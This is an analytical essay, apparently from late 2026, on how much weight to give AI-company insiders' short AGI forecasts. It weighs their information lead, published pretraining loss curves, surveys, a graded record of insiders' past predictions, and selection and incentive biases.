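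By the spring of 2026 he thought these leads had mostly shrunk, because competition forces companies to release models soon after testing them. Anthropic did hold back its Mythos model, but it published test results about a month after its staff began using the model.

### The argument against deferring to insiders

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, three sceptics of AI hype, reached a similar estimate in *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024) and used it to argue that insiders deserve no special deference. They were writing just after news reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all run into problems with their next models. Until a month earlier, the industry had believed that making models larger would keep working for the foreseeable future, but many insiders were now saying otherwise.

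Narayanan and colleagues accept that insiders have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But they put the advantage at a few months at most, because several companies are close to the frontier and some publish their models and methods. They consider that minor for a three-year forecast. They add that most whistleblowers turned out to be relying on the same kind of speculation as everyone else. They don't think technical expertise gives insiders much advantage either, because universities have it too and because AI's course also depends on business and society. They also say that insiders have commercial reasons to promote what their company sells.

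The news reports that prompted the essay are evidence against part of this argument. Staff at three companies knew that their next models were disappointing while outsiders were still hearing that development was going well. This private information was valuable even if the leaders' public statements were not, so an acquaintance at an AI company who speaks frankly may be a better source than its chief executive.

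The next advance is stronger evidence that insiders' early knowledge matters. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, the reasoning model that OpenAI announced within days of the essay. Pretraining had left the two about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability and GPT-4o scored 127. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Outsiders already knew about the method from o1, but OpenAI's staff had a better idea of how much it would improve models. A lead of a few months can matter a great deal if a new method starts to work during that time.

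The reliability of the "few months" figure depends partly on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Shlegeris and the three sceptics cite these models as evidence that companies have few important secrets. A commenter on Shlegeris's post objected that open models do well on published benchmarks but are much further behind elsewhere, partly because their developers do less to keep test questions out of the training data. Shlegeris concedes that open models probably learned a lot from the outputs of closed ones, so their developers' own methods may be further behind than the scores suggest.

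Another reader said that people inside a company may work on an idea for years before anyone knows whether it will succeed. If so, insiders can see much further ahead in the research pipeline than 2.5 months. But the same reader admitted that some of those ideas never work, and a third pointed out that employees confident in their own approach may ignore better research elsewhere.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

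On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published a record of how well the company's models predict text after pretraining, which lets outsiders check how much OpenAI had kept private. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that the record would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify publishing it.

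The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give a model the first three words and note the probability it assigns to "chocolate" as the next one. Do this for every word in a large sample, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results. A lower number means better prediction. (Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.)

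*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave the correct next token therefore rose by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17).

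The nine-month gap is far longer than Shlegeris's estimate, but it probably overstates how much earlier OpenAI's staff knew about the acceleration than the public did. In February they had at most one or two models on the new trend, so they couldn't have told a lasting acceleration from a single jump. Outsiders were also using the released models during those months and could see them improving.

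Much of the explanation for the sudden improvement was public as well. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by the forum user gw, argues that people in the field already knew OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new model as the result of two years of research. In gw's account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied the ideas it had saved up and then used computing power that was already available. That would explain the improvement even if AI had not taken over much of the research. It would also make the new pace a poor guide to 2028, because OpenAI could use up that backlog only once.

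The record contains information that outsiders could hardly have worked out. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz notes that pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and that an internal model is now well ahead of GPT-6.2, the best released one. Raschka, an outsider, argued throughout 2025 that pretraining wasn't reaching a plateau, and took the record as confirmation. But pretraining at OpenAI had come close to a plateau, and staff would have known about the slowdown and when it ended.

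Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Mowshowitz still thinks the acceleration is probably real, so he takes the record as further support for a view he already held. People typically react this way to a good leak about a trend they have partly noticed.

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer released his company's curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) says that companies rarely share such data and that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Staff who can see the loss of a model in training therefore have a rough idea of how strong the next release will be. They know less about the one after that, which may not have begun training.

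METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed was also visible in public data. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the scores of Anthropic's released models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, had been rising about twice as fast since late 2025. OpenAI's progress had sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, so Anthropic may simply have had the same speed-up later. If this is right, METR's access mattered mainly for finding the cause, which is what Anthropic redacted the most.

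Holding back a model doesn't necessarily hide what it can do. gw guesses that either GPT-6.2 or an internal model with the same pretraining solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow. Outsiders could learn about that ability from the proof, even without access to the model.

### Agreement about the present, disagreement about 2030

In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) asked US adults and Anthropic staff mostly the same questions in August 2026. According to a Korean summary of the survey, 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered, and the two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. One might expect them to disagree about this if the employees' forecasts came mainly from secret knowledge of what AI can do.

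Among staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their present work by then, compared with 5% of US workers.

The survey suggests that the disagreement is mostly about how fast AI will improve from here. It can't settle the matter, because it compared staff with the general public rather than with well-informed outsiders, and staff asked what AI can do now may not have considered unreleased models. Sacher and colleagues also found that employees get more out of the tools. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of staff but 26% of the public said that a task suited to AI takes a quarter of the time or less with its help. Someone who saves that much time every day will find rapid progress easier to imagine, but a programmer outside the company can get the same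 experience with a paid subscription.

### Why the lead may grow

Shlegeris expects insiders' knowledge lead over outsiders to grow if one company pulls clearly ahead, for instance because its AI speeds up its own research. The company would have less reason to release its best models and could keep them for internal use. Outsiders might also learn less from what it did release, since finished products reveal less about the underlying model, and they might hear less gossip. He worries that companies would become most secretive when outsiders most needed to know what AI they had.

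If METR is right that Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as it used to be, a 2.5-month lead there also now represents as much progress as a five-month lead once did. AI companies' recent openness about pretraining reduces insiders' advantage, but that openness depends on the companies' goodwill, and Anthropic's redactions in the same month show its limits.

### A yardstick for the gap

An insider's lead in months can be converted into a difference in percentage points. Suppose the acquaintance sees evidence three months before a well-informed outsider does, and both would draw the same conclusions from it. The acquaintance's probability today is then what the outsider's will be in three months, so the two probabilities should differ by about as much as the outsider's usually changes in three months.

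Published forecasts give some idea of how much more insiders know. The table converts changes in medians into changes in the chance that the event happens by a fixed deadline, assuming it has the same chance of happening every year. The deadline is the end of 2029, except in the last row, where it is the end of 2027.

| Forecast | Period | Before | After | Points per quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
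| ESPAI researchers, machines can do every task | 2022 to 2023 | 13% | 17% | 1 |
| Lifland, AGI | Mid-2024 to April 2025 | 29% | 41% | 4 |
| Kokotajlo, AGI | April to December 2025 | 64% | 43% | 7 |
| Kokotajlo, automated coding | First quarter of 2026 | 51% | 69% | 18 |
| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | August to November 2026 | 33% | Over 50% | Over 17 |

The first three rows each cover several quarters, so they don't show movements that cancelled out. The last two rows are quarters with large movements for a forecaster who follows AI full time. The quarter between them was quiet, and Lifland and colleagues reported in August that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. Five points is a reasonable figure for an ordinary quarter, but it was too low for much of 2026.

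A rough calculation supports a figure of this size. A listener who gives AGI by the end of 2029 a 10% chance will eventually move to either 100% or 0%. If 10% is the right figure, the average squared change is

0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09

A good forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, so the squared changes from separate quarters add up. Dividing the total of 0.09 by the 12 quarters until the end of 2029 gives 0.0075 a quarter, and the square root of that is about nine percentage points. This average includes the rare quarter in which AGI arrives or suddenly looks certain, so the change in an ordinary quarter should be smaller.

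Because revisions go in both directions, a longer lead increases the difference less than proportionally:

typical difference ≈ 5 points × √(lead in months ÷ 3)

Shlegeris's 2.5 months gives a difference of 4.6 points. A ten-month lead like the one OpenAI's staff had on o1 gives about nine.

The acquaintance's 50% is 45 points above the 5% implied by the LEAP panel's answers. If an insider's usual head start on information explains about five of those points, the other 40 come from judgement about how to extrapolate trends, which obstacles to take seriously and how to read the same public news. If a listener who follows that news already puts the probability at 10–30%, the gap is 20 to 40 points, and most of it still comes from judgement.

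An insider may have seen something exceptional. The clearest recent example is METR's assessment of Anthropic, which led Lifland and colleagues to make the last revision in the table. Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report supplied some of the base rates for AGI, also moved strongly towards shorter timelines. He says in *Updates from METR report* (2026) that AI was already speeding up research much more than he had realised. But even a revision of 17 or 20 points would cover less than half of the gap between the acquaintance and the panel.

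Evidence strong enough to close the whole gap between a listener's 10% and an insider's 50% should be rare. A well-calibrated listener who starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50% before the deadline, because AGI would have to arrive in half of the cases where they reached 50%, and it arrives in only 10% of cases overall. If the times when the listener reaches 50% were spread evenly over 12 quarters, an insider who sees evidence one quarter earlier would have at most about a 1 in 60 chance of having just seen evidence that strong.

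The yardstick assumes that the lead Shlegeris estimated for safety research also holds for timelines. It assumes that the listener keeps up with the field, and that a percentage point matters equally at every probability, although a move from 5% to 10% doubles the probability and a move from 50% to 55% raises it by only a tenth. It also assumes that companies will keep publishing at roughly the present rate. If one stopped, its staff could be a year ahead without anyone outside knowing.

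Even so, the acquaintance's account looks unusual by this measure. They attribute 15 percentage points to confidential evidence, three times as much as an outsider's forecast moves in an ordinary quarter. By the formula above, an ordinary lead would have to be 27 months long to make that much difference. The listener can ask when the acquaintance first reached 50%. If it was last spring, most of what they had seen by then has probably become public, and the listener has already counted it. If they were at 35% until October and then saw a new model's results, they may know something the public doesn't.

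## How insiders' short forecasts have turned out

The databases of old forecasts contain almost none that put AGI within three years, but people at AI companies have made many since 2023. The acquaintance's claim is best compared with dated forecasts, whose wording is on record, by people who had access to a leading AI developer at the time. Most of these forecasts have not come due, so the outcomes known so far are mainly for narrower predictions by the same people.

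### Shane Legg's date

Shane Legg has held his forecast the longest, since before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that he expected human-level AI between 2025 and 2028, with a 90% interval from 2018 to 2036. In 2011 he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that he still thought there was a 50% chance by 2028.

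Legg said he formed this view around 2001, after reading a book by Ray Kurzweil, and TIME also reports that the forecast is more than two decades old. He expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would make algorithms that could exploit both increasingly valuable. He thought that during the 2020s it would become possible to train a model on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI. None of this came from inside information, so if AGI arrives by 2028, the best long-range forecast by an insider will have been made without it.

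Giving the same answer for years is less consistent than it sounds, because every year without AGI should lower the chance of getting it by a fixed deadline. Legg's three dates from 2011 lie close to a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of late dates. On that curve, the chance of AGI by the end of 2025 was about 39%. Once 2025 had passed without it, the chance by the end of 2028 should have been

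(0.50 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) ≈ 0.18

A narrower curve he published in December 2011 gives a probability of about a third, but in 2025 he was still saying 50%. Evidence since 2011 must therefore have raised his odds by a factor of two to five. The progress of deep learning could easily justify that increase, though he may also have grown attached to the 50% figure.

Legg's forecast is for an easier kind of AGI than the acquaintance's. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, minimal AGI is an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which could also do things like develop new scientific theories, three to six years after that. The acquaintance's standard, matching skilled people in nearly all cognitive work, falls between the two.

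### Kokotajlo before, during and after OpenAI

Daniel Kokotajlo made forecasts before, during and after his time at OpenAI. According to AI Futures Project, his median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2029 by August 2021. The first two are inferred from the probabilities he gave for 2040. After he joined OpenAI in 2022, his median dropped to 2027 and stayed there until early 2025, several months after he had left. By January 2026 he had pushed it back to December 2030, but he later moved it earlier again in response to that year's news.

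Public evidence and his own thinking had moved his median by about forty years before he had any inside access. Working at OpenAI moved it by two years at most, and even that change may be partly due to ChatGPT, which came out at about the same time. His time at OpenAI will have improved his forecast if AGI arrives in 2027. If AGI arrives in 2029, his forecast from before he joined will have been exactly right, and the one he held as an employee will have been two years too early.

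### Ten forecasts of AGI

Most of the wording in the table comes from jessicata, a forum writer who collects and grades AI predictions every year. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes Amodei's forecast from the 2025 World Economic Forum in Davos. Only Legg and Kokotajlo gave a numerical probability.

| Forecaster and access | Made | Forecast | Falls due | December 2026 |
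|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind co-founder | 2011 | 50% by 2028 | End of 2028 | Open |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2023 | In an hour's talk, like "a generally well educated human", in two or three years | 2026 | Depends on definition |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI employee | February 2024 | 50% within three years | February 2027 | Open |
| Elon Musk, head of xAI | 2024 | "probably be smarter than any single human next year" | End of 2025 | Failed |
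| Dario Amodei | January 2025 | "better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027 | End of 2027 | Open |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | January 2025 | "probably like 3-5 years away" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Open |
| Elon Musk | 2025 | Superintelligence in 2025, or "next year for sure" | End of 2026 | Open, with under four weeks left |
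| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | 2025 | AGI "will probably get developed during this president's term" | January 2029 | Open |
| Sholto Douglas, Anthropic researcher | 2025 | AI able to automate any white-collar job "by 2027-2028, near guaranteed end of decade" | 2028 to 2030 | Open |

Musk's forecast for 2025 is the only clear failure. jessicata graded it "mostly false" and noted that AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge. But in October 2025 the best AI agent could do only 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects to a professional standard, and a system smarter than every human would have done more.

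Amodei's 2023 forecast has probably come true as he worded it, since seeming well educated in an hour's conversation is a low bar by today's standards. But critics point out that he said "two or three years" in 2023 and "2-3 years" again in early 2025, and they compare him with Musk, who has said almost every year since 2015 that fully self-driving cars were about a year away. Amodei's defenders reply that the two statements describe different abilities, and that holding an educated conversation is much easier than outperforming almost everyone at almost every task. They seem to be right about the wording, but someone who heard both interviews could reasonably have concluded each time that AGI was three years away.

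Hassabis's forecasts have changed more as they should, with the estimated wait for AGI getting shorter over time. In late 2024 he spoke of ten years. In January 2025 he said three to five, and Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that he now says two to three. The last change is what you would expect if his predicted date had not changed. He also sets a high standard for AGI, requiring a system that could invent something like general relativity from what Einstein knew.

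How people score Anthropic's forecast will probably also depend on definitions. The company expected AI that could match the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work on a task for days or weeks. AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics but struggles to run a café. One of jessicata's readers pointed out that the forecast is more modest than it seems, because keeping up with a laureate for a few weeks is easier than making a prize-winning discovery, which takes years. In an undated interview in Fandom's *Scenario*, Legg predicted that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s, "though many people won't accept that this has happened". That may prove true, but it also makes the forecast impossible to disprove.

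### Predictions about narrower things

Insiders' narrower predictions have outcomes. The table includes seven whose deadlines have passed, or whose outcome is already clear.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2011 | Within eight years, one system that has learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language | About two and a half years late |
| Geoffrey Hinton, then part-time at Google, 2016 | AI makes radiologists obsolete within five years | Missed |
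| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | Missed |
| Altman, January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Debatable |
| Mark Zuckerberg, head of Meta, 2025 | AI writes most of the code for Meta's work on coding agents in 12 to 18 months | Probably right |
| Julian Schrittwieser, Anthropic researcher, 2025 | Models work autonomously for a full eight-hour day by mid-2026 | Debatable |
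| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Right, but far too cautious |

The system Legg predicted arrived in 2022, when DeepMind published Gato, a single model that handled text, images, video games and a robot arm. He had expected it within eight years, and it took about ten and a half. His 2009 hardware forecast was also too early. He thought computers capable of 10^18 operations a second would be commonplace by 2020, but the first supercomputer to pass that speed on the standard test did so in 2022.

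Amodei's prediction about code was wrong on any sensible reading. jessicata's readers argued about whether he meant lines of code or economically useful code, and one linked to an analysis that found the prediction false even for lines of code at Anthropic. AI has since taken over most of the coding at the leading companies, so he was right about the direction but set the date too early. Zuckerberg's more modest prediction is therefore very likely correct.

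AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counts Altman's prediction as a miss, which seems harsh because many programmers were already delegating work to AI agents in 2025. The site tracks what it considers the loudest AI predictions, and only one of the first five to be settled came true.

Whether Schrittwieser's prediction came true depends on the type of work and how often the model has to succeed. By spring 2026, AI could often finish very large software tasks when success was easy to check, but the longest tasks that METR found a model could complete 80% of the time were about three hours long. Everyday work is harder for AI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimated task lengths were 33 times as long as those AI could handle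 at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google.

OpenAI's forecast shows that insiders can also be too cautious. In 2025, the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. In September 2026, its own model seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem. Either the company publicly understated its expectations or its staff did not foresee the advance. In both cases, anyone who took the forecast at face value would have expected too little.

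Of the seven predictions, two clearly came true on time, three failed and two are debatable. Under Laplace's rule, the two clear successes give the next such prediction a (2 + 1)/(7 + 2), or 33%, chance of coming true by its deadline. Counting the debatable ones as successes raises this to 56%. Even if all seven were independent and typical, the first estimate would have a 90% interval of 11% to 60%.

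This record does not prove that insiders are overconfident. If each prediction had a 50% chance of coming true, two or fewer would still come true about 23% of the time. However, most of these forecasters sounded more than 50% confident.

Two of the three outright misses were about how much work AI would take over, in radiology and in programming. The clearest success was about what AI would be able to do. Seven cases are too few to establish that insiders predict AI's abilities better than its adoption, but it would make sense, because an employee can see what a model can do and has no special knowledge of hospitals. If the pattern holds, it favours the acquaintance, whose forecast only requires AGI to exist, not to be in use.

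### What other people expected

Outsiders have also been wrong. AI researchers surveyed in 2022 thought AI would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. 80,000 Hours notes that it could definitely do so by 2024, and perhaps a year earlier. The researchers expected a wait of about five years, but it took two at most. That error is at least as large in proportion as most of the insiders' errors, but in the other direction.

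The sceptic Gary Marcus has been right and wrong. He correctly predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of a set of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. But he called a forecast by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, "pure fantasy". By Todd's account, Schmidt was one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Schmidt had left Google years earlier, so his foresight did not come from inside information either.

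Some outside forecasters did very well over short periods. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which people predicted benchmark scores for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the median was 60% and the result was 72.6%. Their largest error was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they underestimated the score by 20 points. These medians were much more accurate than the public forecasts Musk and Amodei made for the same year. The comparison is a little unfair to Musk and Amodei, because the survey asked about tests with known current scores, and taking the median of many answers reduces the effect of individual mistakes.

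Over longer periods, opinion has moved towards the insiders. Legg gave his 2028 date in a series of interviews with 37 experts. The median date among those who gave full answers was 2035, according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014). The computer scientist Michael Littman, answering the same question, said 2062. Eli Lifland, who has never worked at a frontier company, had a median of 2060 in 2021 and 2035 by January 2026, while Kokotajlo's moved only from 2029 to 2030 over the same period. This is some evidence for the people who expected AGI early, but it is weaker evidence than an outcome would be, because outsiders may be moving towards insiders partly out of deference.

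People may reach opposite conclusions about a forecast even when they can check it. In the *AI 2027* scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote with others after leaving OpenAI, the largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion and says events overall have moved at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. But Naam finds that the tasks AI could manage in the scenario were more than 110 times as long as those it could manage in real work at OpenAI and Google.

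Both can be true because task length grows exponentially. A factor of 110 is about 6.8 doublings, so if task length doubles every four months, the scenario was a little over two years ahead of actual progress. Some of that gap comes from comparing messy everyday work with tidier tasks, which would make the scenario look too fast even if its rate of progress were right. But Naam also finds that the gap widened between June and October, and the difference in tasks alone would not explain that.

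In March 2025, Fortune reported that many researchers regarded the company leaders' forecasts as marketing spin. Almost two years later, the dispute about AGI is still unsettled. The leaders' forecasts of what AI could do by now have been more accurate than those of the researchers who expected AI to solve a Millennium Prize-type problem in about 2054.

### How far the record can be trusted

The ten AGI forecasts provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts would. Four come from Anthropic or its staff, and two each come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. Eight are still open, and nearly all of those come due between the end of 2026 and 2030. If AGI arrives in 2028, several will look accurate together, and if progress stalls, they will all fail for the same reason.

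Insiders and outsiders also react to the same news. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* tracked repeated forecasts by well-known figures, including Amodei and Hassabis. During 2025, the dates given by Amodei, Kokotajlo, Lifland and the forecasting site Metaculus all moved later. Everyone in the sample who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. If insiders relied mainly on secrets, they would probably change their forecasts before outsiders did. The data don't show such a lead, but they are too coarse to rule out one of a few months.

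jessicata found that most graded predictions about 2025 had overestimated AI, but warned that people who make notable short-range predictions tend to be the ones who expect AI to be impressive. Eight of the ten AGI forecasts also come from founders, chief executives or a company itself, speaking in public. The acquaintance is an employee talking to a friend. Thousands of such conversations must have taken place since 2023, and almost nobody wrote down what was said.

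The best available correction for lateness is Todd's finding that what company leaders expected in six months took six to 18, or one to three times as long. The listener can apply it to the acquaintance's own curve, which has a 10% chance of AGI in 2027 and about 25% in each of the next two years if it hasn't arrived before:

| If events take | Chance of AGI by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|
| As long as the acquaintance expects | 50% |
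| Twice as long | 22% |
| Three times as long | 10% |

In the middle row, the three years to the end of 2029 cover only the first year and a half of the acquaintance's curve. A system like Gato took 1.3 times as long as Legg expected, which is within Todd's range. Hinton gave radiologists five years, and hospitals still employ them ten years later, so his forecast has already taken twice as long as he expected and could still fall outside the range. The discoveries OpenAI predicted came sooner than it expected.

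The record of insiders therefore supports about a 20% chance that a claim of this kind is right, though anything from 10% to 50% is defensible. Nobody knows whether a correction based on six-month predictions holds for three-year ones. The delay could be longer, because more can go wrong in three years, or shorter, because AI is now speeding up the research.

Musk's latest deadline passes on 31 December, the date by which Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance comes in February, and Anthropic's deadline follows shortly afterwards. A miss by Musk would add little evidence, because he missed much the same forecast a year ago. So would a miss by Kokotajlo, because he gave only even odds. A miss by Anthropic would matter more, because the company was forecasting less than two years ahead and knew more about its next models than anyone outside.

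## Selection, incentives and repeated sources

Someone who expected AGI in 2045 might never have applied for the acquaintance's job or, if hired, might not have brought the subject up at a party. A listener could therefore hear many short timelines even if AGI were far away. How often that happens depends on who takes these jobs, which forecasts people pass on, what speakers gain by making them, and how many speakers got their date from someone else. The listener can usually check each of these with a question or two.

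### Who takes the job

People who think AGI is close have more reason than others to try to build it. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI researchers therefore probably expect AGI too early, and AGI researchers even more so. In the corrected version of the 95-forecast database, AGI researchers gave dates about two decades earlier than other AI researchers.

Selection alone could produce a gap that large. Suppose AI researchers' median dates for AGI follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten years, and the tenth with the earliest dates go into AGI research, knowing nothing that their colleagues don't. Their average date would still be about 17.5 years earlier than the whole field's and 19.5 years earlier than that of the colleagues who stayed out. Actual career choices depend much less strictly on timelines, which would shrink the gap, but AI researchers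 also disagree by more than this example assumes, which would widen it.

However, AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they understand the problem better. AI Impacts could not rule this out, and treats the two decades as a rough upper limit on the bias. It also expects most of the bias to be in the smaller group, because losing a few optimists hardly changes the larger group's average. In the example, that average becomes only two years later.

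This kind of bias matters less when a forecast comes from an explicit procedure that anyone can repeat. The acquaintance's 50% is mostly judgement, so the listener should ask what date they expected before they took the job. If they already said 2029, the forecast didn't come from working there, as was largely true of Legg and Kokotajlo. If they joined expecting 2045, selection for optimism can't explain why they now say 2029, though their colleagues' influence could. A colleague who joined for the salary may be the most useful person to ask, because optimism about AGI is less likely to have drawn them to the job.

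### Which forecasts people pass on

A prediction of AGI in 2029 makes a better story than a prediction of AGI in 2041, which may make it more likely to be published. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* compares this bias with web search results on homeopathy, where more pages contain the phrase "homeopathy works" than "homeopathy doesn't work", probably because people seldom bother to state what they think everyone knows.

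People can also drop the later dates without meaning to. In one of AI Impacts' hypothetical examples, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AGI in a different decade of this century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it. The other five have no reason to, so a reader who collects forecasts from the books finds only the five early ones. Similarly, Ray Kurzweil bet Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but the database recorded only Kurzweil's side as a prediction.

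The effect can be large even in a small group. Suppose insiders' median dates for AGI follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest of 20 insiders will be 1.87 standard deviations, or about 5.6 years, before the mean. The earliest of 100 will be about 7.5 years before it, and the earliest of 1,000 nearly ten.

If the acquaintance's median date for AGI, the end of 2029, is the earliest of 20 insiders' dates, the average insider's median date is around the middle of 2035. Assuming a constant yearly chance of AGI, that later date implies about a 21% chance by the end of 2029, rather than the acquaintance's 50%. The difference arises because the listener heard from the insider with the earliest date, even though no one exaggerated or made a mistake.

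The same problem weakens the report as evidence. Suppose that 30% of insiders would give a date of 2029 or earlier if AGI really were that close, and 10% would if it weren't. An insider picked at random who says 2029 provides a likelihood ratio of 3. But if the listener knows 20 insiders and hears only from whoever is most alarmed, the chance that at least one of them says 2029 is 99.9% in the first case and 88% in the second. The ratio is then only 1.14. (This treats the 20 as independent, which they aren't.)

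The listener should work out how the forecast reached them. If they asked the only insider they know, the forecast needs no correction for selection. If the insider volunteered it, or a mutual friend passed it on because it was alarming, the correction could be large. The best remedy is to ask two or three insiders who have never raised the subject.

Some people with short timelines also keep quiet. In one forum exchange, a forecaster said that people who expected AGI within 15 years often didn't say so in public, or were evasive about their reasons, because they didn't want to help anyone build it. They also risked sounding crazy. This argument was stronger before the heads of the leading companies started giving such dates publicly, though it may still apply to people's technical reasons for expecting AGI soon.

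Others defend the extra attention to short timelines on practical grounds, since AGI in three years would require action now and AGI in thirty would not. That may be a good reason to discuss short timelines more often, but not to think them more likely, and listeners easily confuse the two.

### What the speaker stands to gain

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, who posts as jessicata and later graded the predictions about 2025, published an essay called "The AI Timelines Scam". Taylor argued that money and politics push people to predict dates that are too early. Funders will pay more for an AI project if they think it can succeed soon. Henry Markram predicted in 2009 that his project would simulate a human brain within ten years, and by Taylor's figure the EU gave the Human Brain Project €1.3 billion. Fear of a rival can also increase funding. Taylor's example was Japan's Fifth Generation project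 of 1982, an expensive attempt at AI that failed.

Taylor also thought the field discouraged doubters. When Gary Marcus listed things deep learning couldn't do, some researchers replied that he should propose an alternative, or raise his criticism within the field instead of in the press. Neither reply showed that he was wrong. But one of the researchers Taylor quoted objected that the quotation lacked context and said he was considerably more sceptical about AGI than Marcus was, and Taylor added a note to the essay.

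To show how far the distortion had spread, Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. The executives' deadline was 2029, the same as the acquaintance's.

Many of the essay's readers thought the incentives favored long timelines instead. One said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers, who associated short ones with hype and feared losing their funding when the hype collapsed, as had happened before. Another argued that the most convenient position is that AGI is far off but narrower AI will be hugely important, because that view attracts money without requiring anyone to think about the dangers. A third said that most of the people they knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, so the need to please investors couldn't explain their views. A defender of the essay replied that nonprofits and universities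 sell advice, and that a both promising and frightening technology is good for their business.

The most damaging objection to Taylor's essay was that somebody could write an equally persuasive one about bias towards long timelines, or towards almost any other opinion. People's incentives affect how much we should trust what they say, but we can't use them to work out when AGI will arrive. Taylor admitted that the essay would have been very different, or wouldn't have existed, if the technical arguments for short timelines had seemed to have merit.

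Six years later, one commenter wrote that they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. They said the boosters of 2019, whatever their incentives, had been "straightforwardly directionally correct" that people underrated AI, though "AGI" may have been the wrong word for what was coming. Anyone who had dismissed the boosters because of their motives would have missed this. But the executives could still be wrong about 2029, even though the boosters were right that people underrated AI.

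An employee talking to a friend has little to gain from a false forecast. The employee may own shares that rise when investors expect AGI, but one conversation won't affect the price. Incentives can still influence what the employee sincerely believes. Believing that their work is about to change the world is pleasant and makes the long hours easier to justify. The friend can test for this by asking when the company's main rivals will reach AGI. If the employee expects AGI by 2029 only from their own company, loyalty may explain some of the forecast.

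### Cheap talk and costly acts

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Actions can be more convincing. An employee might stop saving for retirement or give up equity to speak freely, and a company might delay a training run while its rivals carry on.

These acts are good evidence that people mean what they say, but sincere people can be wrong about dates. Many of the AI founders whose forecasts proved too early were surely sincere. The acts also reveal less about a person's probability than they seem to. Suppose a delay costs a company $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage if the new model turned out to be dangerous. The company should delay if it thinks the chance of danger is above 5%. An outsider who sees the delay can't tell whether the company's leaders put the chance at 6% or 50%, and a model can be dangerous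 without being AGI.

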